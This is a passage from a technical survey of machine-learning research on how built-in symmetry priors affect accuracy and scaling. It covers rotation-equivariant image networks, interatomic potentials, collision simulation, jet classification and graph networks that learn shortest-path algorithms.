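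The missing prior also affects how best to divide computation between examples and parameters. Bachmann and colleagues found that, for a fully connected network trained with $C$ operations, the best number of examples grows as $C^{0.65}$ and the best number of parameters as $C^{0.35}$. For transformers, both exponents are about 0.5. With ten times the computation, a fully connected network should therefore train on about 4.5 times as many examples, and a transformer on about 3.2 times as many.

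### Adding a rotation symmetry

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, measured how the value of a prior changes with the size of the dataset. Both of their main networks are convolutional, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a rotation symmetry to the shift symmetry. The baseline is ConvNeXt. The structured version, ConvNeXt-C4, is equivariant to quarter turns, which move each pixel of a square image exactly onto another pixel. It keeps four sets of features, one for each orientation, and applies correspondingly turned copies of the same filters. When a layer combines the four sets, its weights depend only on the turn between them:

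$$y_r = \sum_{s=0}^{3} W_{(s-r)\bmod 4}\; x_s .$$

Here $x_s$ is the set of features for orientation $s$, and $y_r$ is the new set for orientation $r$. This sharing reduces the parameter count from 50.3 million to 8.4 million and the arithmetic by 37%.

The final classifier receives all four sets and can give them different weights, so it can still use the fact that photographs are usually upright. Hölzl and colleagues also built an invariant version, which first converts the features into numbers that don't change under quarter turns.

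They trained the networks from scratch, meaning from random weights, on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images each. They also pretrained two of the networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on the same datasets. The table shows average accuracy across the datasets, with three runs for each.

| Network | From scratch | After ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 57.3% | 84.5% |
| ConvNeXt with quarter-turn augmentation | 49.5% | – |
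| ConvNeXt-C4, invariant | 62.5% | – |
| ConvNeXt-C4, equivariant | 67.5% | 81.6% |

Trained from scratch, equivariant ConvNeXt-C4 was on average 10.26 percentage points more accurate than ConvNeXt and was ahead in all 27 pairs of runs. The largest gain was 27.87 points, on photographs of aircraft, where accuracy rose from 29% to 57%. The smallest was 1.8 points, on the largest dataset, PCam, a set of images from tissue slides.

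A straight line fitted to the nine gains gives

$$\text{gain} = 52.74 - 9.72 \log_{10} N ,$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. The predicted gain is 18.5 points with 3,300 images. It falls by 9.72 points with each tenfold increase in data and reaches zero at about 267,000 images.

This break-even point is only a rough estimate. It is slightly beyond the size of the largest dataset, and the fit uses nine separate datasets that differ in subject matter as well as size. For example, the gain was 9.5 points on photographs of food but only 2.7 on a smaller dataset of scenes. Without the aircraft dataset, the fitted drop per tenfold increase in size is 6.23 points instead of 9.72.

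Hölzl and colleagues repeated the comparison with a transformer that uses convolutions and a related model that is equivariant to quarter turns. The average gain was similar, at 10.54 points, but its decline with dataset size was not statistically significant across all nine datasets. The gain on the aircraft photographs was only 2.6 points, so dataset size alone does not determine how much a symmetry helps.

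Part of the benefit may come from having fewer parameters, because smaller networks tend to overfit less. The invariant and equivariant versions have the same number of parameters but differ by 5 points, so size cannot explain the whole benefit. But when Hölzl and colleagues started from a much smaller ConvNeXt, the gain fell from 11.84 points to 4.80. They take this as a hint that larger equivariant networks could gain even more. The drop would also be expected if the large baseline had been too big for the datasets.

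When trained from scratch, ConvNeXt-C4 scored 10.26 points higher on average than the ordinary ConvNeXt, but after both were pretrained on ImageNet it scored 2.84 points lower. Pretraining improved the ordinary ConvNeXt by 27 points on average, far more than the symmetry did. The 2.84-point deficit may be slightly too large because of CIFAR-100, where ConvNeXt-C4 reached 75.7% from scratch but 62.5% after pretraining, which suggests that the fine-tuning settings did not suit it. Without CIFAR-100, the average deficit is 2.3 points.

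Hölzl and colleagues conclude that pretraining can substitute for the symmetry. They add that pretraining tended to help the ordinary network most on the datasets where the symmetry helped most, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because both gains are measured against the accuracy of the same network trained from scratch. A dataset on which that network did unusually badly will therefore show a large gain in both cases.

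In the simple crossover model, the unavoidable error of ConvNeXt-C4 may come from having fewer parameters rather than from a false symmetry, since the equivariant version can use orientation. Comparing the two networks at equal parameter counts after pretraining would help separate these explanations.

### Rotated training images and upright datasets

Training the ordinary ConvNeXt on randomly rotated copies of the images lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points on average. The network did learn the symmetry, since 90% of its predictions stayed the same when the test image was rotated, compared with 66% without augmentation. But the test photographs were mostly upright, so it had learned to handle views that rarely appeared in the test, and it could no longer use orientation as a clue. Hölzl and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to interference between the orientations during training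 in a network of limited capacity.

The size of this drop in accuracy depended heavily on the amount of data. On the aircraft photographs, augmentation lowered accuracy from 29% to 16%, but on each of the three largest datasets the drop was about one point or less. More realistic rotations, of up to 30 degrees, lowered accuracy by 2 points on average. The random crops that helped the fully connected networks so much also produce plausible photographs, whereas most quarter turns do not.

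The datasets with the most rotational symmetry did not gain most from ConvNeXt-C4, which is also surprising. Hölzl and colleagues measured this symmetry by training a small classifier to distinguish original images from randomly rotated ones. A score of 50% means rotation makes no detectable difference. The highest expected score is 87.5%, because a quarter of the "rotated" images are rotated by zero degrees. The tissue slides scored 50.2% and gained 1.8 points, while the aircraft photographs scored 87.6% and gained 27.87 points.

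These two datasets also differ greatly in size, so comparing them cannot show that symmetry is irrelevant. Across all nine datasets there was no clear correlation, but nine are too few to rule out a moderate one.

A likely explanation is that the equivariant network assumes only that the same features are worth detecting at every orientation, not that orientation is irrelevant to the label. This assumption can hold for edges and textures even when the whole picture is always upright. Hölzl and colleagues tested whether the classifier used orientation by replacing its four blocks of weights with their average. This lowered accuracy by 9.19 points in the networks trained from scratch and by 4.90 in the pretrained ones. The invariant version, which discards orientation, did worse than the ordinary ConvNeXt on photographs of scenes (27.7% against 35.8%), perhaps because the sky's position at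 the top helps to classify a scene.

### Small datasets in 2025 and 2026

Plain vision transformers still do badly when trained from scratch on small datasets. *Dynamic self-ensemble on multi-exit residual vision transformer for small-data image classification* (Limantoro, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares many networks in this setting. The paper's own network, ReSEViT, is a hybrid that also combines the predictions of several of its layers.

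| Network | Type | CIFAR-100 (50,000 images) | ImageNet100 (130,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Transformer | 65.7% | 71.4% |
| CvT-13 | Hybrid | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 74.0% | 83.4% |
| Conv2Former-N | Convolutional | 77.2% | 85.1% |
| ReSEViT | Hybrid | 81.1% | 85.2% |

When trained on half of ImageNet100, ReSEViT still reached 79.2% accuracy, but ViT-B fell 34 points to 37.7%. That drop probably overstates the effect of the missing prior. If both networks still trained for 100 epochs, halving the data also halved the number of training steps. ViT-B is also larger, with about 86 million parameters, while the others have 28 million or fewer.

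Patch size also matters a great deal. The CIFAR-100 result for ViT-B in the table uses patches of 4 by 4 pixels. With the usual 16 by 16 pixels, a CIFAR image has four patches, and accuracy was only 46.6%.

A transformer of suitable size can do well without pretraining. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) classified 40-by-40-pixel images of single cells. They trained eight networks from scratch on between 256 and 16,384 images per class. The most accurate, a transformer with 1.9 million parameters and 8-by-8-pixel patches, beat several convolutional networks and, once there was enough training data, large pretrained models too. However, the pretrained models needed enlarged images, and the researchers retrained at most their final stage, so full fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

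Other comparisons favour convolution. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuned convolutional networks beat compact transformers on small medical datasets, including one on cervical cells in which no patient's images appeared in both the training and test sets.

The differences between such studies may come partly from unequal pretraining. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, Graemer and Di Caprio (2026) re-examined a reported advantage for convolutional networks on microscope images of living cells. They trained convolutional networks and transformers with matched settings and never split cells from the same original image between the training and test data. Trained from scratch, a convolutional network reached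 88.0% accuracy and a transformer 87.8%. The next table shows how much several choices changed accuracy.

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the convolutional network | +3.4 |
| Pretraining the transformer | +2.7 |
| Patches of 8 by 8 instead of 16 by 16 pixels | +0.9 |
| Changing early layers more slowly during fine-tuning | −0.5 |
| Best pretrained convolutional network instead of best pretrained transformer | +0.1 |

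The last difference was not statistically significant, but three runs per network are too few to prove that the two are equal. Training the early layers more slowly was part of the standard fine-tuning recipe for one of the transformers, and it probably hurt because microscope images look very different from the photographs used for pretraining. Pretraining also mattered more than size. The smallest pretrained network, with 4 million parameters, reached 90.0% and beat a convolutional network seven times larger that was trained from scratch.

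The convolutional network gained slightly more from pretraining than the transformer did, so these results do not support the common expectation that pretraining helps transformers more because they have more to learn. Graemer and Di Caprio also trained small networks to imitate larger ones, which raised accuracy by up to 2.4 points, again a larger difference than the choice between convolution and attention made.

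Pretraining does not always bring convolutional networks and transformers level. In *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation*, Kaya, Bilik and Stainvas (2025) fine-tuned pretrained networks on between 32 and 2,166 pairs of images to work out the geometric relation between two camera views of the same scene. With the most data, the transformers had the lowest errors. In the most closely matched comparison, a transformer had an error of 0.17 and a convolutional network 0.24, although both had about 87 million parameters and the same pretraining on 400 million captioned images.

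With only 32 pairs, a smaller convolutional network did best, but its lead over the best transformer was not statistically significant. Freezing a transformer's early layers improved its results when data was scarce, so part of its difficulty came from having too many weights to adjust. The pattern resembles the one from 2020, but with tens to thousands of examples instead of millions.

### Test images from a different source

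In all of these results, the test images came from the same source as the images used for fine-tuning or training from scratch, although the pretraining images often came from elsewhere. Hölzl and colleagues also took the networks they had trained from scratch and tested them on images from other sources. The table shows the advantage of ConvNeXt-C4 over ConvNeXt in percentage points.

| Training data | New test data | Advantage on the original source | Advantage on the new source |
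|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | Dog photographs from another collection | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | Another collection of scenes | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| PCam (tissue slides) | Slides from other hospital sources | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The symmetry's advantage carried over to the new sources but was not consistently larger there. In each case, the network that did better on the original source also did better on the new one. After pretraining on ImageNet, the ordinary ConvNeXt was ahead by 4.45 points on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the test set. None of these shifts consists mainly of 90-degree rotations, so the symmetry does not guarantee robustness to them.

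In the camera experiment, the more flexible networks were more robust to a change of image source. Kaya and colleagues trained networks on real driving scenes and tested them on computer-generated scenes of flying objects. One transformer did about as well as the convolutional networks on the driving scenes but better on the generated ones. All the networks were pretrained, some on very different collections, so the result does not isolate the effect of architecture. For blurred cell images, Kagiyama and colleagues found similar robustness across convolutional networks, transformers and large pretrained models.

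## Do symmetry priors still help on large physics and chemistry datasets?

Chemists simulate a molecule by computing the force on each atom, moving all the atoms a tiny step and repeating. Density functional theory, the standard way to compute these forces from quantum mechanics, needs so much computation that it limits simulations to small systems or short times. A machine-learned interatomic potential learns to reproduce its results much faster. It takes the element and position $r_i$ of every atom and predicts the total energy $V$. The force on atom $j$ is then

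$$f_j = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial r_j},$$

which points in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. Many recent models instead predict the forces as a separate output. This is faster, but a simulated molecule may then slowly gain or lose energy.

The symmetries of this task are exact, unlike those of photographs. Under the laws of physics, a molecule's energy stays the same when the whole molecule is shifted, rotated or reflected in empty space, or when the labels of two atoms of the same element are swapped. Building these symmetries into a network therefore doesn't impose a false assumption that limits its accuracy, though the network can still perform worse than a flexible one if it is slower or harder to train.

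### Three kinds of advantage

Researchers describe how error falls with scale by fitting a formula such as

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E .$$

Here $L$ is the error on new examples, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training data. The first term is the error from the network being too small, the second is the error from having too little data, and $E$ is the error that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become.

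A prior can lower $A$ or $B$, which gives a constant-factor advantage, or raise an exponent, which gives an advantage that grows with scale. Suppose a flexible model has a data term of 1.0 and $\beta = 0.25$. With 1,000 times as much data, the term falls to 0.18. A structured model with half the $B$ and the same exponent ends at 0.09, still half the flexible model's term. A structured model that also starts at 1.0 but has $\beta = 0.5$ ends at 0.03, almost six times lower than the flexible model's term. A prior can also lower $E$, which matters most when the model and dataset are already large.

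Training takes roughly $C = \xi N D$ operations, where $\xi$ depends on the architecture, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a bigger network and more data. With the best split, both terms fall at the same rate, and the error is

$$L = E + \frac{F}{C^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

A symmetry can therefore improve the data exponent without improving the compute exponent $\gamma$, if the parameter exponent gets worse.

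### Colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) found this in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* for simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. Each object's surface is a mesh of triangles, with about 5,500 triangles per scene. The network receives the meshes at two moments and predicts where every corner will be at a third. The symmetry is exact as long as the direction of gravity rotates with the scene.

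The study compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which stores points, directions and rotations alongside ordinary numbers and transforms them to match when the scene is shifted, rotated or reflected. Both networks treat the triangles as an unordered set and move each object as a rigid body. The standard transformer therefore also has strong priors, but it lacks this built-in symmetry.

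Brehmer and colleagues trained networks of several sizes with compute budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations and enough data that no example had to be repeated. They set $E$ to zero in their fits.

| Exponent | Standard transformer | Symmetric transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters ($\alpha$) | 0.909 | 0.348 |
| Data ($\beta$) | 0.379 | 0.734 |
| Compute ($\gamma$) | 0.268 | 0.236 |

The symmetric transformer had about half the standard transformer's error at every budget. Based on its fitted exponent, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. On the fitted curves, its error is 2.3 times the symmetric transformer's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest, but the gap may not be shrinking, because the uncertainty intervals for the two compute exponents overlap.

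The best way to use extra computation also differs between the two networks. With ten times the computation, the standard transformer does best with about five times the data and twice the parameters, while the reverse is roughly true for the symmetric one. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the symmetric network needs very few of its geometric channels to model free flight under gravity, but many more parameters to detect collisions precisely.

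In a second experiment, they fixed the budget at $10^{18}$ operations and reduced the number of distinct examples. The symmetric transformer's lead widened substantially, as expected. But the standard transformer became just as data-efficient when it trained on randomly transformed copies of the examples for thousands of passes. When data was plentiful and training made a single pass, the transformed copies made no difference and the symmetric transformer was still ahead, so its lead there cannot come from a shortage of data.

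It is less clear that the symmetric transformer saves time. Training times could differ tenfold between two networks that use the same number of operations, partly because the symmetric one performs many small operations that use the chip inefficiently. If it ran ten times slower per operation, most of the 13-fold saving would disappear. Brehmer and colleagues expect better software to reduce this penalty, but they leave open which network would then be more efficient in practice.

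### Thirty-four million molecules

On molecules, the advantage of symmetric networks grew with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four message-passing networks to predict energies and forces, using 34 million molecules once each. The networks differ in the geometric information that atoms pass to one another:

- The unconstrained network uses the relative positions of atoms as plain numbers, without any rotation symmetry.
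- EGNN uses ordinary vectors, which rotate with the molecule.
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, which do not change under rotation.
- eSEN uses higher-order tensors, which can describe patterns with several lobes where a vector gives only one direction.

The table shows their exponents and how much error remains after a tenfold increase in data or computation. The data columns apply when the amount of data limits accuracy.

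| Network | Data exponent | Error left after 10× data | Compute exponent | Error left after 10× computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 49% | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 41% | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 32% | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 18% | 0.403 | 40% |

The parameter exponents rise in the same order, from 0.28 to 0.82, so nothing here offsets the better data exponents. According to the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's error is 2.4 times that of eSEN at $10^{16}$ operations and 4.4 times at $10^{17}$. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical hardware. The symmetric networks' advantage grew with GPU-hours, so their slow operations do not cancel it in this experiment.

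Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that equivariance matters more as scale increases. The evidence is less direct than it looks in the table. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their data exponents range from 0.39 to 0.75, so symmetry alone cannot explain the differences between them. Raising the highest tensor order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also improved its compute exponent, although this adds no new symmetry. Much of the gain probably comes from richer geometric features, which a symmetric design makes practical. The data exponent differs much less between the unconstrained network and the simplest symmetric one (0.31 and 0.39), and even these two differ in other ways. For example, the unconstrained network got worse as it became deeper, while the symmetric ones kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers.

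The theory of symmetry gains does not predict such large differences either. The molecules here average 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, and rotation symmetry removes only three of these dimensions. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula, this raises the exponent by less than 4%, however smooth the target is. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make the same point in general terms and call for a new theory.

They also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry through training. Adding a penalty for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule raised the data exponent slightly and lowered the parameter exponent. The compute exponent stayed the same, and each example took six times as much computation. In another test, they trained on only 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. The unconstrained network eventually overfitted without rotated copies. Adding them returned its compute exponent to 0.14,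 the value for a single pass over all the data, but eSEN's lead kept growing. In the collision experiment, by contrast, transformed copies made the standard transformer as data-efficient as the symmetric one.

### Fixed and learned interaction radius

Most interatomic potentials also assume locality, connecting only atoms within a fixed cutoff, commonly 6 to 12 ångströms (Å). For comparison, a chemical bond is 1 to 2 Å long. With a 6 Å cutoff, four rounds of message passing can carry information 24 Å, but only if there are atoms in between to pass it on.

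When 12 Å of empty space separates two charged molecules, no edge connects them, so the total energy the network predicts does not depend on the distance between them, however much training data it has. In reality, a pair of single charges at that distance has an energy of about 1.2 electronvolts, roughly ten times the typical error of current models on a whole molecule.

The review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems in which long-range forces matter, including pairs of charged molecules, vapours and interfaces between materials. Local models can describe a liquid accurately and still get its vapour wrong. However, short-range networks with a suitable effective cutoff can solve some benchmarks that seemed to need explicit long-range terms.

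A transformer needs no such cutoff. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained an almost unmodified language-model architecture on raw atomic coordinates, without a neighbour graph or built-in rotation symmetry. They used 4 million molecules from Open Molecules 2025, which covers biomolecules, metal complexes and electrolytes.

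The trained network had learned a form of locality. In its early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly as $1/r^2$ with their distance $r$, and most of the drop came within 6 to 12 Å, the range of the usual hand-picked cutoffs. In later layers it fell more slowly, roughly as $1/r$. Kreiman and colleagues defined each atom's effective radius as the distance that contains 90% of its attention. This radius was nearly the same for all atoms in the early layers, but in later layers it was larger for isolated atoms than for tightly packed ones. In one layer it varied from 2 to 15 Å, which a fixed cutoff would not allow.

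Kreiman and colleagues compare the $1/r^2$ and $1/r$ patterns to electrostatic forces and energies. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that the network had learned electrostatics, because an attention weight is not a force. In a more convincing experiment, they replaced the real energies with artificial ones that fell as $1/r$, $1/r^2$ or $1/r^4$, and trained a separate transformer on each. The attention fell more steeply when the artificial energy did. The learned exponents were clearly off with little data, but they came closer to the true ones as data and network size grew.

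### Accuracy on unfamiliar chemistry

Kreiman and colleagues also compared a transformer of about one billion parameters with a small version of eSEN. Both trained on the same 4 million molecules, using about $10^{20}$ operations each. The test molecules had chemical compositions unlike those in the training set.

| | eSEN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Energy error (meV) | 129.8 | 118.0 |
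| Force error (meV/Å) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Time for a system of 100 atoms (ms) | 26.3 | 17.2 |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower than eSEN's, but its force error was 41% higher. Simulations use forces to move the atoms, so neither network is clearly better. The transformer was faster despite having over 150 times as many parameters, because eSEN reuses its parameters many times for each atom and edge, and because chips and software suit the transformer's operations better.

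In short simulations of ten molecules, the transformer reproduced the distribution of distances between atoms better than two versions of small eSEN, judged against a larger model trained on much more data. However, the forces it predicted directly did not conserve energy. Kreiman and colleagues had to fine-tune the transformer to compute forces from the energy, which fixed the problem but made training less stable.

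The transformer also had help learning rotation symmetry, because Kreiman and colleagues trained it on randomly rotated molecules. Afterwards, the forces it predicted for a rotated molecule pointed almost exactly where they should, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. The experiment is good evidence that a network can do without a fixed cutoff and can learn rotation symmetry from deliberately rotated examples instead of having it built in.

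Neither approach protects against every kind of unfamiliar chemistry. Creed and colleagues describe how potentials trained mostly on relaxed structures commonly underestimate how strongly atoms resist being pushed out of place. Rotation symmetry cannot prevent this, because a stretched bond is not a rotated version of a relaxed one. The remedy was to add distorted, high-energy structures to the training data. Which data are chosen can also matter more than how much. In one comparison that Creed and colleagues cite, potentials trained on 400,000 carefully chosen structures matched or beat potentials trained on a collection 250 times larger.

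### Which symmetries can a model learn?

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to, is the best-known geometric model without built-in rotation symmetry. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had this symmetry built into the way it placed atoms. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, dropped the constraint and used randomly transformed training examples instead. Brehmer and colleagues recount that its developers, like those of a model for the shapes of small molecules, found no benefit in equivariant architectures. However, AlphaFold 3's change of design was not a controlled test of how the two approaches scale.

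Several recent interatomic potentials drop rotation symmetry, but nearly all of them keep the symmetries under shifting the whole structure and reordering its atoms. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, explain this by estimating how many transformed copies of a structure a model would need in order to learn each symmetry. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 Å.

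| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Reflection through a point | 2 |
| Rotation of neighbours within 4 Å | About 20,000 |
| Shifts in a repeating box 10 Å wide | About 1 million |
| Reordering 30 neighbours | $30!$, or about $3 \times 10^{32}$ |

The figure for rotations is the number of squares 0.1 Å wide that would cover a sphere with a radius of 4 Å. It counts only the directions in which a distant atom can lie. Including the turns around each direction would multiply it by about 250, to 5 million. A large dataset could cover even this many, because it contains many similar groups of atoms in different orientations, but it could not cover $30!$.

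These counts include each copy as a separate fact to learn, so they are of little use for networks that already share most of their computation between atoms. Kreiman and colleagues added position codes to their transformer, which made its predictions depend on the order of the atoms. After training, shuffling the atoms changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV on average, under 5% of the model's error. This is consistent with Bigi and colleagues' estimate, because apart from the position codes, a transformer processes all atoms in the same way.

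Bigi and colleagues found that potentials without built-in rotation symmetry can be faster and more accurate than fully constrained ones when trained on large datasets. They often need more passes over the data because they have to learn the symmetry from it. If the remaining asymmetry matters, averaging the predictions over several rotations can remove most of it. These potentials still ignore the order of the atoms and connect each atom only to its neighbours, so the constraints they drop are mainly rotation symmetry and energy conservation.

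### Do these results conflict?

The data exponent rose with symmetry in both experiments, from 0.38 to 0.73 for collisions and from 0.31 with the unconstrained network to 0.75 with eSEN for molecules. The parameter exponent fell with symmetry for collisions but rose for molecules, which is why symmetry gave a constant-factor advantage for collisions and a better compute exponent for molecules. The tasks differ a great deal, since the energy of a molecule varies smoothly while forces in a collision change almost instantly. The collision experiment isolates the effect of symmetry better because it compares two transformers of similar design.

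The two experiments on molecules are harder to reconcile. If the curves of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh continued to $10^{20}$ operations, the unconstrained network would have more than 25 times the error of eSEN. Kreiman and colleagues trained with about that many operations, and their transformer was slightly better than eSEN on energies and moderately worse on forces. This is partly because the curves are for training on fresh data, whereas Kreiman and colleagues reused 4 million molecules many times with a small eSEN. A larger eSEN might have done better. The flexible networks also differ. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because training became unstable as they grew. Kreiman and colleagues also met instability, but handled it by restarting with a lower learning rate and using large batches. The poor scaling exponent of the unconstrained message-passing network may therefore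 not apply to flexible models in general.

Claims for equivariance from smaller comparisons are open to a similar doubt. Creed and colleagues note that its efficiency gains often disappear once researchers control for the extra parameters it brings. They think it is still unresolved whether to build in the symmetry or let the model learn it, and that the case for building it in is strongest when data are scarce.

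A comparison on materials adds little evidence, though its results seem to favour symmetry strongly. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models*, Trikha, Chu and colleagues (2025) found a data exponent of 0.242 for EquiformerV2, a symmetric network, and 0.052 for a transformer. At those rates, ten times as much data would leave 57% of the error for EquiformerV2 and 89% for the transformer. However, they say they have too few results to establish how the transformer scales, since it needed about ten times as much computation to reach a reasonable error. The transformer also received each atom's absolute position and its place in the list, so it had to learn to ignore shifts and reordering as well as rotations.

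### When geometry is not informative

A correct symmetry may also help little if the answer depends mostly on information that the symmetry does not affect. Classifying jets at the Large Hadron Collider is a good test. Jets are narrow sprays of particles produced in collisions, and physicists want to know what kind of particle started each one. The relevant symmetry comes from special relativity and covers rotations and changes in the observer's velocity. The beam and the detector break this symmetry, so symmetric networks receive extra reference directions that let them learn how far to depart from it.

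Favaro, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers*, trained a standard transformer and several symmetric ones on three datasets of around 100 million jets each. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of about 1,000 and estimated the loss each design would approach as it grew. The table compares the standard transformer with L-GATr-slim, the best symmetric one overall.

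| Dataset | Information about each particle | Standard transformer | L-GATr-slim | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLASTop | Energy and momentum | 0.2335 | 0.2196 | 6.0% |
| JetClass | Energy, momentum, particle type and track displacement | 0.4030 | 0.3706 | 8.0% |
| JetSet | Energy, momentum and 19 other measurements | 0.4203 | 0.4198 | 0.1% |

In ATLASTop, the task is to recognise jets from top quarks. A top quark's decay affects the masses of groups of particles, which networks can compute from energies and momenta. In JetSet, the task is to find the type of quark that started the jet, and the best clues are tracks that begin slightly away from the collision point. The networks receive these displacements as plain numbers that have no role in the symmetry. The pattern also appeared within JetClass, where the symmetry helped a lot with top quarks but hardly at all with Higgs bosons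 that decay into bottom quarks, which displaced tracks already identify well.

Here the symmetry prior lowers the loss at which the model levels off, but does not improve the scaling exponent. On JetClass, the standard transformer even had the larger parameter exponent, 0.70 against 0.55, because it levelled off quickly at a worse loss. Comparing exponents can therefore mislead when models level off at different losses. Favaro and colleagues did not vary the amount of data, so part of the gap between these limiting losses may reflect limited data and could shrink with more.

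Pretraining on more data did not clearly make up for the missing symmetry either. Favaro and colleagues pretrained a 48-million-parameter L-GATr-slim on the 100 million jets of JetClass, then fine-tuned it to recognise top quarks. When set to accept half of the top-quark jets, it also accepted one in 693 of the other jets. OmniLearned-L, a network without this symmetry, accepted one in 688, with 423 million parameters and about ten times as many pretraining jets. At a stricter setting that accepted 30% of the top-quark jets, OmniLearned-L did better, accepting one in 3,486 of the other jets, compared with one in 3,062 for L-GATr-slim.

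Whether the symmetry is worth building in depends on which resource is scarce. *How to scale your HEP ML models*, an October 2026 guide to such comparisons, recommends fixing one budget and letting each architecture use its own best size and settings within it. It adds that the ranking may change when the budget is GPU-hours, energy or distinct training examples instead of operations. Software can also change the ranking. Favaro and colleagues cut the training time of the original L-GATr from 166 hours to 57 by improving its code, while the standard transformer's time fell from 15 hours to 9 and L-GATr-slim's from 27 to 16. On ATLASTop and JetClass, the standard transformer was the best choice when a processor had at most a millisecond for each jet, and L-GATr-slim was better with more time.

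## When do set and graph models work on larger inputs than they were trained on?

Message-passing networks and set models accept inputs of any size, because they apply the same rule to every element. If a model has learned the correct local rule, it will also work on larger inputs. But other rules may fit the small training inputs equally well and fail on larger ones. Larger inputs can also push the model's internal values far outside their training range, since the sum over 1,000 similar elements is about 100 times the sum over 10.

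*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) describes a four-layer message-passing network trained to classify quivers, which are graphs whose edges are arrows. The researchers took quivers from two families and scrambled each with 5 to 25 random mutations, operations that reverse the arrows at one vertex and add or cancel others. The network had to identify the original family. After training on 800 quivers with seven or eight vertices, it correctly classified 99 of 100 quivers with nine vertices. These had only one more vertex than the largest training examples, and Howard and colleagues leave open how well the network would do on much larger quivers, where four rounds of messages may not reach from one side to the other.

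### Shortest paths on four nodes

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node. It starts with $d = 0$ at the source and $d = \infty$ elsewhere, then repeats the update

$$d(v) \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} \big[\, d(u) + w(u,v) \,\big],$$

where $w(u,v)$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. Each node also counts as its own neighbour at distance zero, so an estimate never rises.

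Suppose a graph has a source S and edges S–A (length 4), S–B (length 1), A–B (length 2), A–C (length 1) and B–C (length 5).

| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, the route through B lowers the estimate for A to 1 + 2 = 3. The estimate for C still uses A's old value of 4, so it becomes correct only in round 3.

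This update has the form of a message-passing layer. The message from $u$ to $v$ is $d(u) + w(u,v)$, and the layer combines the messages by taking their minimum. If the minimum is part of the architecture, the network only has to learn to add two numbers. If the layer adds up its messages instead, the network has to recover the smallest one from a sum. This is possible in principle, because for small $T$

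$$\min(a,b) \approx -T \log\!\big(e^{-a/T} + e^{-b/T}\big),$$

but the network then has to learn an exponential and a logarithm.

### Algorithmic alignment

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, turn this comparison into a definition. A network consists of $n$ modules, which are small fully connected networks. It aligns with an algorithm if there are functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ that would make it carry out the algorithm when they replace the modules, and if each of them is easy to learn:

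$$n \cdot \max_i\, C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M .$$

Here $C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$ is the number of examples a module needs to learn $f_i$ to within an error of $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A smaller $M$ means better alignment. A graph network aligns well with Bellman–Ford because each module has to learn only one step, whereas a single fully connected network would have to learn the whole loop.

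Xu and colleagues prove that $M$ examples are enough for the whole network, but the proof assumes that each module trains separately on correct intermediate answers. Networks normally train on final answers alone, so Xu and colleagues tested the idea in experiments on sets of objects. All the models fit their training data perfectly.

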